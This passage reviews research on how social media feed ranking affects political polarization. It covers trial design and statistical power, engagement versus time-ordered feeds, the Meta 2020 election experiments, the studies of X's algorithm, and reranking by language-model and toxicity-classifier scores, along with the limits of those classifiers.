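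A longer trial can show whether an effect lasts, but more participants leave before it ends. Piccardi and colleagues observed people for three days without any change and then reranked their feeds for seven days, which is long enough to detect a reaction but not to see whether people get used to the new feed. Industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so a trial has to run longer than that to estimate the effect once they have adjusted.

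A study can lose most of its participants before it ends. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 who installed the browser extension, 16,823 completed the first survey, but only 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey.

Attrition does the most harm when it differs between groups. Suppose the angriest partisans find a calmer feed boring and uninstall the extension. The remaining treated group would look less polarized even if nobody had changed their mind. This can happen even when dropout rates are equal, because angry people might leave one group while busy people leave the other. Piccardi and colleagues compared the dropout rates and checked whether different kinds of people left each group, and found no sign of either problem. Stray and colleagues also found no difference in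 survey completion between their arms. Their one-week requirement could not have excluded people who left because of a new ranking, since nobody's feed changed during the first 14 days. The results still describe only people patient enough to keep a research extension installed.

Reranking also slows the feed. If only the treated group had to wait, people in it might use the platform less, and the researchers could mistake this for an effect of the ranking. Stray and colleagues therefore had their server wait 500 milliseconds before returning any feed, including the unchanged feeds of the control group. The total wait on most platforms was one to two seconds. Piccardi and colleagues imposed a delay of about three seconds in every group. An equal delay makes the comparison fair, but both groups then use a slower platform than the real one, which matters when interpreting results on time spent.

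Both trials worked only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, so some participants could have seen the original ranking on a phone for up to 70% of their use. This probably makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of changing the whole feed. Scaling it up in proportion would be a guess, because nobody knows whether doubling the exposure doubles the effect, and desktop users may differ from everyone else. Piccardi and colleagues also required that at least 5% of a person's feed be political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened, so their result applies to people who see a fair amount of politics on X.

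The largest gap in this kind of evidence is the effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people with a browser extension does not alter what their friends share or what politicians write. If a whole platform stopped rewarding attacks, politicians might write fewer of them, and a user's friends might share fewer. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to further reduce polarization, partly because less polarized users tend to share less polarizing posts. This is plausible but still a prediction. Writers could also learn to express the same contempt in politer words that a classifier would reward.

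A platform could test this by assigning whole regions or communities to different rankings instead of individual users, but the results would be less precise. If people within a city influence one another, a trial with 20 cities in each arm has a precision closer to that of a sample of 20 people than of 20 million.

### How many people a trial needs

Small effects need large samples. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

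n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, known as 80% power. For an effect of 0.03 SD, close to what Stray and colleagues found, the formula gives about 17,400 people per group.

Asking the same question before the trial allows a much smaller sample, because much of the variation between people was there at the start. If the first and last answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, that factor is 0.36, which reduces the sample to about 6,300 per group. Analysts sometimes subtract the first answer from the last instead, which multiplies the sample by 2(1 − r) and gives about 7,000 per group at r = 0.8. When r is below 0.5, subtraction requires a larger sample than ignoring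 the first survey.

In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 22% of those who took the first survey also took the last. At that rate, a trial that depended on the final survey would have to start with about 28,000 people per group for 6,300 to finish it.

Choosing between two objectives is harder still. If both reduce polarization but one reduces it by 0.02 SD more, detecting the difference takes about 39,000 people per group, or 14,000 with a good baseline measure. A designer can therefore have decent evidence that both rankings beat the default but almost none about which is better.

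The same arithmetic can be applied to published results. Multiplying an estimate's standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest effect that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting. In Stray and colleagues' trial, the standard error on the polarization index was between 0.017 and 0.019 SD for each ranking, so each comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or larger. A ranking that failed to reach significance may still work. Pooling all five rankings reduced the standard error to 0.012 SD and the smallest reliably detectable effect to about 0.034 SD.

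Piccardi and colleagues used a pilot of 70 people to choose their sample size, aiming for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 2 to 2.5 degrees. The final estimate of 2.11 degrees has a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, which implies a standard error of about 1 degree. With a standard error that large, a true effect of 2 degrees would reach significance only about half the time. When power is this low, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, so the true effect may well be smaller than 2.11 degrees.

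### Measures taken from behavior

Platforms cannot survey everyone every week, but they record what people approve of, and those records can reveal whether users divide into camps. On X's Community Notes, for instance, the software uses each rater's past ratings to infer a position on a line, so that people who rate alike sit close together. If the positions form two peaks with few people in between, the raters are divided. One common summary is the bimodality coefficient,

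b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis how much of it lies far from the center. It equals 1 when half the raters sit at one point and half at another, about 0.56 when they are spread evenly along the line, and 0.33 for a bell curve.

Another approach works directly from yes-or-no votes, without placing voters on a line. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) sorts voters into two like-minded groups and compares agreement inside the groups with agreement among all voters. Suppose three people approve only posts A and B, and three others approve only posts C and D. Exactly half the voters approve each post, so overall agreement is 0. Agreement inside each group is 1, so polarization, the difference between the two, is also 1. If the voters had instead approved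 posts at random, overall agreement would still be low, but agreement inside the groups would be barely higher. Such random votes score between 0.05 and 0.18 on the paper's three polarization indices. The indices therefore distinguish a population that disagrees in many different ways from one that has split in two.

Measured agreement also depends on the formula. The simplest agreement index that Faliszewski and colleagues examine, which they criticize, gives a score of 0.10 when voters approve a random half of the options and 0.49 when they approve a random quarter. The second group approves fewer options but has no more in common. On this index, a platform could appear to have increased agreement among its users by making its approval button harder to find.

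Behavioral measures also depend on which posts the ranking shows. If a new ranking replaces arguments about abortion with posts about road repairs, users will approve of more of the same posts, and both kinds of measure will fall even though no opinion has changed. The group of people who rate posts can also change, for example if the most committed partisans lose interest and leave. A fair comparison requires the same people to rate a fixed or randomly chosen set of posts before and after the ranking changes.

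Even a perfect measure of how people divide into camps would capture their disagreement, not their dislike of each other. Hostility could fall while the camps stay the same, which is roughly what supporters of conflict transformation hope for.

Researchers usually track hostility in behavior by running a classifier over what people write. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a lecture about the trial by one of its organizers, Budak (2026) lists the reliance on toxicity scores among the trial's difficulties. While building their rankings, Stray and colleagues dropped a nuance classifier because it mostly responded to comment length, and a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts. If they had used either as an outcome, they would have reported changes in comment length or swearing as changes in the quality of discussion. If a platform already demotes posts that a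 classifier scores as toxic, a lower average score in its feeds is not evidence that its users have changed.

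## The starting point: engagement, time order and what users say they want

On large platforms, a new ranking objective nearly always has to replace predicted engagement. The two most familiar alternatives are to show the newest posts first and to rank posts by what users say they want to see. Neither was designed to reduce polarization, but both are easy to explain to users, and researchers have compared both with engagement ranking using posts from real feeds.

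### Why engagement became the default

Platforms value engagement mainly as a way to retain users. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), their leaders care most about long-run retention, which they track with counts such as daily active users, and would generally give up a lot of engagement to raise it. Most platforms depend on advertising revenue, so they need people to keep coming back. But *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that retention is too broad a goal for deciding which of two posts to put first. One post hardly changes whether somebody opens the app next month. Software can predict likes and replies for every post, so platforms rank by those predictions instead.

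Ranking by engagement works well for retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly time-ordered feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. A few such results are public. In 2018 Facebook found that time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020 time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. On Twitter, a group kept on time order since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

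These figures don't isolate the effect of engagement predictions, because the ordinary feeds also used quality scores and the time-ordered feeds usually kept some filters. Even so, few companies will voluntarily adopt an alternative that cuts the time users spend on their platforms by a fifth.

### How engagement can favor hostile posts

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents than posts about political allies. Cunningham and colleagues report that people shared posts about opponents about twice as often.

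That correlation does not prove that the ranking favors hostility, because people may follow angry accounts. The feed itself can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose quality and engagement were unrelated, but a feed showed only posts that scored well on the two combined. A post low in one would need to be high in the other to appear, so the two would be negatively correlated among the posts people saw. Participants in the workshop knew about this problem, but many still believed that quality and engagement really do conflict, and some had found the conflict to be worse for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently.

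Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest a cause for the mismatch described earlier between X users' values and the posts boosted into their feeds. Participants' values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (average rank correlation 0.30), but slightly negatively with the values that the For You ranking boosted (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

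Replies may be the reason. Participants' values correlated with the posts they liked or reposted (between 0.22 and 0.41), but showed little or no correlation with the posts they replied to (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagements, but X's published weights were far higher for replies than for likes. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too.

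Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop experimentally, and their data on which posts people engaged with came from only 149 participants. They collected the feeds in autumn 2024, before X lowered the weight on replies, so replies may now matter less, depending on how the other weights changed. But the formulas that X and Meta described in 2026 still add up predicted reactions, so the basic problem remains.

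### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares two timelines for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, to separate the effect of the ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. One timeline was the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown them, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged what the author was expressing, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

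The table gives the difference between the timelines in SD. A positive number means that the engagement timeline scored higher.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking minus time order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | 0.37 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | 0.24 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | 0.24 |
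| Reader's feeling toward own side after reading | 0.08 |
| Reader's feeling toward opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers reported feeling slightly happier after seeing the engagement timeline, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to what they enjoy. Readers slightly preferred its tweets overall but liked its political tweets less. The ranking seems to have been decent at finding entertainment that people wanted but poor at doing the same for politics.

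None of this shows that the ranking had made anyone more polarized. The 0.17 SD in the table can't be compared with the effects of about 0.03 SD in the last section's trials, because the SDs here describe the spread of ratings of individual tweets, while those trials measured general attitudes. Someone can feel worse about Republicans just after reading a tweet and still give them the same thermometer rating a month later. The study also covered only one point in time, and its participants were fairly young and Democratic. But the results were similar when GPT-4 judged what the tweets' authors were expressing, which makes it less likely that the results came from participants misreading their opponents.

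### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to simulate a third timeline. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want to see tweets like it. The new timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty, with ties broken at random. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline.

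The timeline ranked by stated preferences also contained fewer tweets from the other side, which accounts for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility fell because the ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. A Democrat who didn't want to see a Republican's attack on Democrats might still want to see a Democrat's attack on Republicans, and the ranking would keep that tweet. Readers' feelings toward the two sides after reading did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking.

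This was a limited test of the idea. Engagement ranking had supplied about half of the tweets, so users may have had few civil posts from opponents to choose from. Agan and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found the reverse on Facebook for race and religion, where following stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own group. People may prefer their own political side more deliberately than they prefer their own race or religion. In another version of the simulation, Milli and colleagues broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet. That sharply reduced attacks on opponents without adding tweets from the reader's own side, which suggests that stated preference works better when combined with a measure of hostility.

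Platforms cannot ask users about every post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already showed occasional questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" and trained models to predict the answers for all other posts. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Such a model predicts the answer for any single post poorly, but it can still help when the system ranks thousands of posts. Surveys are less common across the industry than the workshop might suggest, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) describes their use in recommendation as far from pervasive.

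Users' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants at the workshop said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get quite different answers. A platform can try several wordings until one gives it an innocent-looking reason to demote posts it already wanted to demote. Some former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, calling the result "what users want" would hide the company's choice.

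The published results are modest but encouraging. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, it tried a model that predicted dislikes from actions such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussion rose by 4.3%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-run retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

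Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, which may lead them to reject changes that improve quality too early. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. At Facebook, users whose feeds used fewer quality scores were more active after a month but less active after two years.

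Buttons and settings let users state a preference more directly, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use them, and the rest get the default. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on. When hiding was the default, 35% left the counts hidden. If a platform offers a calmer feed as an opt-in setting, most people will probably never see it.

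### Three experiments during the 2020 election

The largest tests of time order and other changes to the default feed took place on Facebook and Instagram from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Meta ran them with outside academics, who had the final say on the analysis. Meta could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to time-ordered feeds. Posts from sources the researchers classed as untrustworthy took up a 70% larger share of what people saw on Facebook and a 20% larger share on Instagram. Political content increased on both. On Facebook, people also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. These changes could support a case for or against time order in political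 discussion. The switch did not significantly change affective polarization, disagreement on issues or political knowledge.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports another experiment, which removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users clicked and reacted less, and they saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. But they also knew less about the news, by about 0.07 SD. Their political opinions did not detectably change.

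The remaining experiment tested the idea that people become polarized because they mostly hear from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook gave a lower ranking to all posts, including nonpolitical ones, from friends, Pages and groups that it predicted shared the user's politics. Such sources made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources that leaned neither way rose more. The share of uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81%, a drop of about one post a day. Unlike time order, this treatment did not significantly change the time users spent on Facebook. Seven of the eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective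 polarization, moved by 0.03 SD or less, and none of the eight changes was significant.

One likely reason is that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook. People also partly offset the change, because when they saw a post from a like-minded source, they were more likely to engage with it than the control group was.

In a separate analysis of the three experiments, Cunningham (2023) complains that almost everyone discussed whether the changes "had an effect" and not how large an effect the experiments could have missed. All three estimates for affective polarization were smaller than 0.03 SD, with margins of error of about the same size. For a thermometer gap with an SD of 35 degrees, 0.03 SD is about one degree. That limit is tight, but the 0.027 SD reduction that Stray and colleagues later found is within it. The time-order experiment had adequate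 power only for effects of 0.032 SD or more, so it could easily have missed a 0.027 SD reduction. The like-minded experiment could detect effects of about 0.019 SD and probably would have caught it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how social media has affected the country as a whole. On average, participants answered the surveys about six weeks after their feeds changed, while their friends and relatives still had the old feed. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 SD would then correspond to 0.3–0.6 SD across society, compared with a rise in affective polarization of about 1.1 SD since 1978. But Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because polarization was growing for about 20 years before social media existed, cable television and talk radio spread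 plenty of partisan content, and many other countries show no similar trend.

### Meta's emergency measures

A more specific criticism concerns the comparison feed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other harmful content, which the time-order paper does not mention. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a separate Meta dataset and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election.

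Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the time-ordered feed. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the difference would have been only about 22% without them. This figure is illustrative, not a corrected estimate, because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. But it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of Meta's algorithm may have come from rules that Meta later withdrew.

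Details of only 12 of the 63 changes are public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One change reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post with a 60% score lost 60% of its distribution. Meta withdrew this measure in early December and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Another, which ended on November 30, demoted posts containing phrases associated with claims of voter fraud. Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes from November 4 to 18 and from December 9 to 23, so the first round took place while these measures were in force and the second soon after Meta had ended some of them.

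According to Jackson, the researchers who ran the time-order experiment stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta made them sound. Their paper did acknowledge that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defense of the experiment as a comparison with the feed Meta was running at the time, but a weaker defense of general conclusions about Facebook's algorithm, because readers did not know that the feed was in an unusual state. The criticism applies less directly to polarization, but if the emergency measures had already removed some of the most inflammatory posts, switching people to time order may have changed less than in an ordinary year.

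### Switching the algorithm on

The Meta time-order experiment could only test moving people off the algorithmic feed. X lets users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a time-ordered feed of accounts they follow, so *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could test switching in both directions without the company's help. The researchers paid American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 finished the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the time-ordered one.

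Each number in this table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. For political views, a positive number means more conservative.

| Outcome, in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

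Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. Among people who started with a time-ordered feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to dislike Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

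The comparison that found no effect from switching off included about 3,760 people, roughly three times as many as the other comparison, so a small sample cannot explain the result. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.045 SD, which is small enough to rule out a reversal of the 0.12 SD shift.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed showed somewhat more conservative posts and more posts from political activists than the time-ordered feed did, and far fewer from news organizations (11% of posts, compared with 27%). People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. They would have kept seeing those accounts after switching back, because a time-ordered feed shows whatever its user follows. When the researchers collected time-ordered feeds at the end of the study, people who had spent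 the seven weeks on the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed on time order. Similarly, people who had used the algorithm for years still followed the accounts it had introduced after they turned it off.

The evidence for this account is good but not conclusive. The 24% who had chosen time order before the study may have differed from the rest, perhaps by wanting more control over what they saw, and may have reacted differently for that reason. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits. The political direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023.

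If the account is right, a trial that only switches an algorithm off measures what the ranking adds for people who already follow the accounts it helped them find. It cannot show how the ranking affected them earlier. This weakens the Meta time-order experiment as evidence that Facebook's algorithm had no influence on political views. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their comparison, since Twitter's ranking had probably influenced whom their participants followed. A better trial would include new users or people switching from a time-ordered feed, record whom they follow, and continue after the ranking changes back. A platform that adopts a new objective should also review the accounts it recommends, because people's follow lists will otherwise continue to reflect the old objective.

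The same argument can't be used to defend the claim that feed algorithms increase affective polarization, because switching on X's algorithm also left polarization unchanged. The experiment may have been too short, or the effect too small to detect. Opposite effects may also have canceled out. The algorithmic feed had more posts from activists but also more entertainment (52% of posts, compared with 42%), which may dilute the politics. That would fit with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who changed only how often people saw hostile political posts on X and did find an effect on affective polarization. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and time order a false one, and these results are a good reason to agree. Both feeds mix many kinds of posts, so switching between them is a crude way to reduce the harmful kind.

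## Ranking by what a post says

A more targeted approach than either of those feeds is to score each political post for attributes such as contempt for the other party or support for violence, and move it up or down the feed accordingly. Language models have made this much easier, because a designer can describe an attribute in a few sentences instead of collecting thousands of labeled examples to train a classifier.

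### From attributes to an order

The main example is an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Whenever a participant opened the For You feed, a browser extension and a server carried out five steps.

1. The extension intercepted the posts that X had selected and sent them to the server.
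2. The server separated political posts from the rest. It used a broad definition from the Pew Research Center that includes officials, activists, social issues, news and current events.
3. A language model checked the text of each political post for eight attributes and gave one point for each that it found.
4. The server labeled a post as hostile if it had at least four points.
5. The server pushed the hostile posts down the feed or, for some participants, added more of them. It then returned the feed to the browser.

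The researchers call the eight attributes "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity":

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship
- social distrust
- social distance, meaning reluctance to have contact with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

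The list comes from a study of 25 short treatments, in which Voelkel, Willer and their team measured these attitudes in people. Piccardi and colleagues looked for the same attitudes in posts, on the theory that reading such posts makes people colder toward the other party.

The four-point rule treats all eight attributes as equally serious. A post that openly supports violence but expresses only two of the other attributes gets three points and is not demoted. A post that combines dislike, distrust, a slanted reading of the facts and a refusal to compromise gets four points and is demoted, although many readers would find it less alarming. Lowering the threshold to three would demote the post supporting violence, but also a good deal of ordinary partisan argument. A designer could instead demote any post that supports violence, regardless of its score.

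Even with the threshold at four, roughly one in ten of the posts that participants saw before the researchers changed anything was hostile. About 32% of the posts were political, and a third of those met the threshold. The language model matched human labels about as well as trained annotators matched each other. That is good enough for an experiment, but the model could still repeat errors that the annotators had in common.

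### What happened on X

The same classifier had already reduced partisan animosity in a laboratory study by Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. Participants read a fixed feed in one of three orders. One ranked posts by engagement, and the other two moved hostile posts down, using scores from either GPT-4 or people. Average partisan animosity was 74.8 with the engagement order, 69.3 with GPT-4's scores and 69.0 with the human scores. Participants spent about five minutes on the feed whichever order they saw.

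A real feed is a harder test, because people choose when to read it and see many other things. Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In the reduced-exposure experiment, which 727 people completed, the treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. In the increased-exposure experiment, which 529 people completed, the treatment group saw 23% more. The added posts fit each participant's political attitudes and came from other participants' feeds, because the researchers couldn't access all of X's posts.

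The table gives the difference between treatment and control on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Out-party warmth, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Out-party warmth, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
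| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Both results from the day after the experiment only just reached statistical significance, but together they are more convincing than either alone. If hostile posts had no effect on warmth, the chance that two separate experiments would both reach significance in the predicted directions would be about 1 in 1,600. This is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

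The experiments also can't establish how warmth depends on the number of hostile posts. Exposure fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by 23% in the other, yet the shifts in warmth were almost the same size. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because they scored higher for hostility, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. The estimates are also imprecise. If warmth changed in proportion to exposure, the added posts would have lowered it by about half a degree, which is within the confidence interval.

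The final survey detected no change in anger or sadness in either experiment, so these effects seem to have been short-lived, although the survey's question may have been too coarse to detect brief anger. Neither experiment significantly affected how calm or excited people felt.

Three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they guessed the study's purpose and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The published data include participants' warmth toward their own party only from before the experiment, so nobody can calculate from them how the gap between participants' warmth toward the two parties changed.

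In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of the eight attributes predicted colder feelings toward the other party: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of facts. They had not randomized the attributes separately, so the result justifies testing a shorter list but not yet adopting one.

The ranking reduced engagement. ScienceBlog reports that people in the reduced-exposure group spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes a slight drop in engagement. The 2024 preprint had reported no significant effect, so people who cite the experiment as evidence that calmer feeds don't reduce engagement may be relying on the earlier version.

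The new rankings ran for only seven of the ten days, which is too short for people to get used to them. With more time, the extra warmth might have built up or faded, and the drop in time spent on the platform might have shrunk, as it did after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. The study also overlapped with Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, Jia told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*. In a quieter month, feeds would probably contain fewer hostile posts, and moving them might have less effect.

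Jia also stressed that the team removed nothing, because removal could raise concerns about censorship. Someone who scrolls far enough can still find the demoted posts, but demoting them instead of removing them made little difference to most readers, who saw 91% fewer of them.

### Rewarding good qualities

A platform that demotes hostile posts still has to decide what to show instead. Perspective API, a free text-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, began as a toxicity classifier, but Jigsaw later added experimental scores for qualities that might help people understand each other. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) lists seven: nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect. Jigsaw built the classifiers for these qualities by training a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on human ratings of about 12,000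 online comments.

Stray and colleagues used these scores for two of their five rankings, one that rewarded good qualities and another that also subtracted bad ones. The second followed this formula:

score = B − ½P − ½T

Here B is the average of the positive attributes, and P and T are scores for what the researchers call persuasion and toxicity. Together, P and T cover qualities such as insults, attacks on identity, moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation. The last three were strongly correlated, so the researchers averaged them into one score to avoid penalizing much the same quality three times.

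Subtraction can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, an angry, well-argued complaint about police conduct has B = 0.6, P = 0.5 and T = 0.3, while a polite notice about a council meeting has B = 0.3 and zero for P and T. On good qualities alone, the complaint ranks first, by 0.6 to 0.3. After subtraction, the complaint scores 0.2 and the notice still scores 0.3, so the notice ranks first. This might surprise a designer who simply wanted more reasoning in the feed.

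### How the classifiers failed

An attribute's name is a poor guide to what its classifier detects. As described earlier, Stray and colleagues dropped "nuance" because it mostly tracked comment length, and profanity because it flagged constructive posts. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* also found a link with length. Among comments about how to protect appropriate protests, those with the highest Perspective scores were much longer than those chosen by engagement or by approval across groups. They were also more substantial, so length does carry some information about quality, but a ranking that rewards length also encourages people to pad their comments. One way to check whether a classifier measures more than length is to compare its scores for comments of similar length but different quality.

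The older toxicity score, Perspective, also had trouble with profanity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared its scores with participants' judgments. Profanity accounted for 82% of the comments that Perspective scored as toxic but participants did not find toxic, including "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Of the comments that participants found toxic but Perspective did not, 39% were attacks on identity and 17% were political. A political feed that relied on this score would have demoted inoffensive swearing and failed to demote many attacks on identity.

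Jigsaw has retrained the model since then, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that serious problems remained. It cites a test that compared Perspective with human judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil posts that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Perspective was also built to score short texts in isolation, without information about who was speaking or to whom, and it ignored everything after the first 501 characters.

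Retraining also caused a problem because Jigsaw often did it without notice. When researchers rescored one standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. A feed with a fixed toxicity threshold would have changed just as abruptly, even though the platform had not changed its ranking.

As of early December 2026, existing users can still call the API, but new projects can't get access. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, says that the company stopped taking usage requests after February, and offers no help with migration. Anyone who wants the positive attributes now has to rebuild them, most likely by prompting a language model. To avoid the same dependence, a platform should use a fixed model version and keep a set of human-labeled posts for testing any replacement.

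### What hiding toxic posts costs

People engage with toxic posts, so platforms have a reason to hesitate before demoting them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured how much engagement a platform might lose. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For two weeks the extension only recorded activity. For the next six, it also hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group, who were not told when the hiding began.

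The extension used Detoxify, an open-source model that predicts what share of people would call a text toxic, and hid anything that scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies in the treatment group's browsers and lowered the average toxicity score of what the group saw by 73%.

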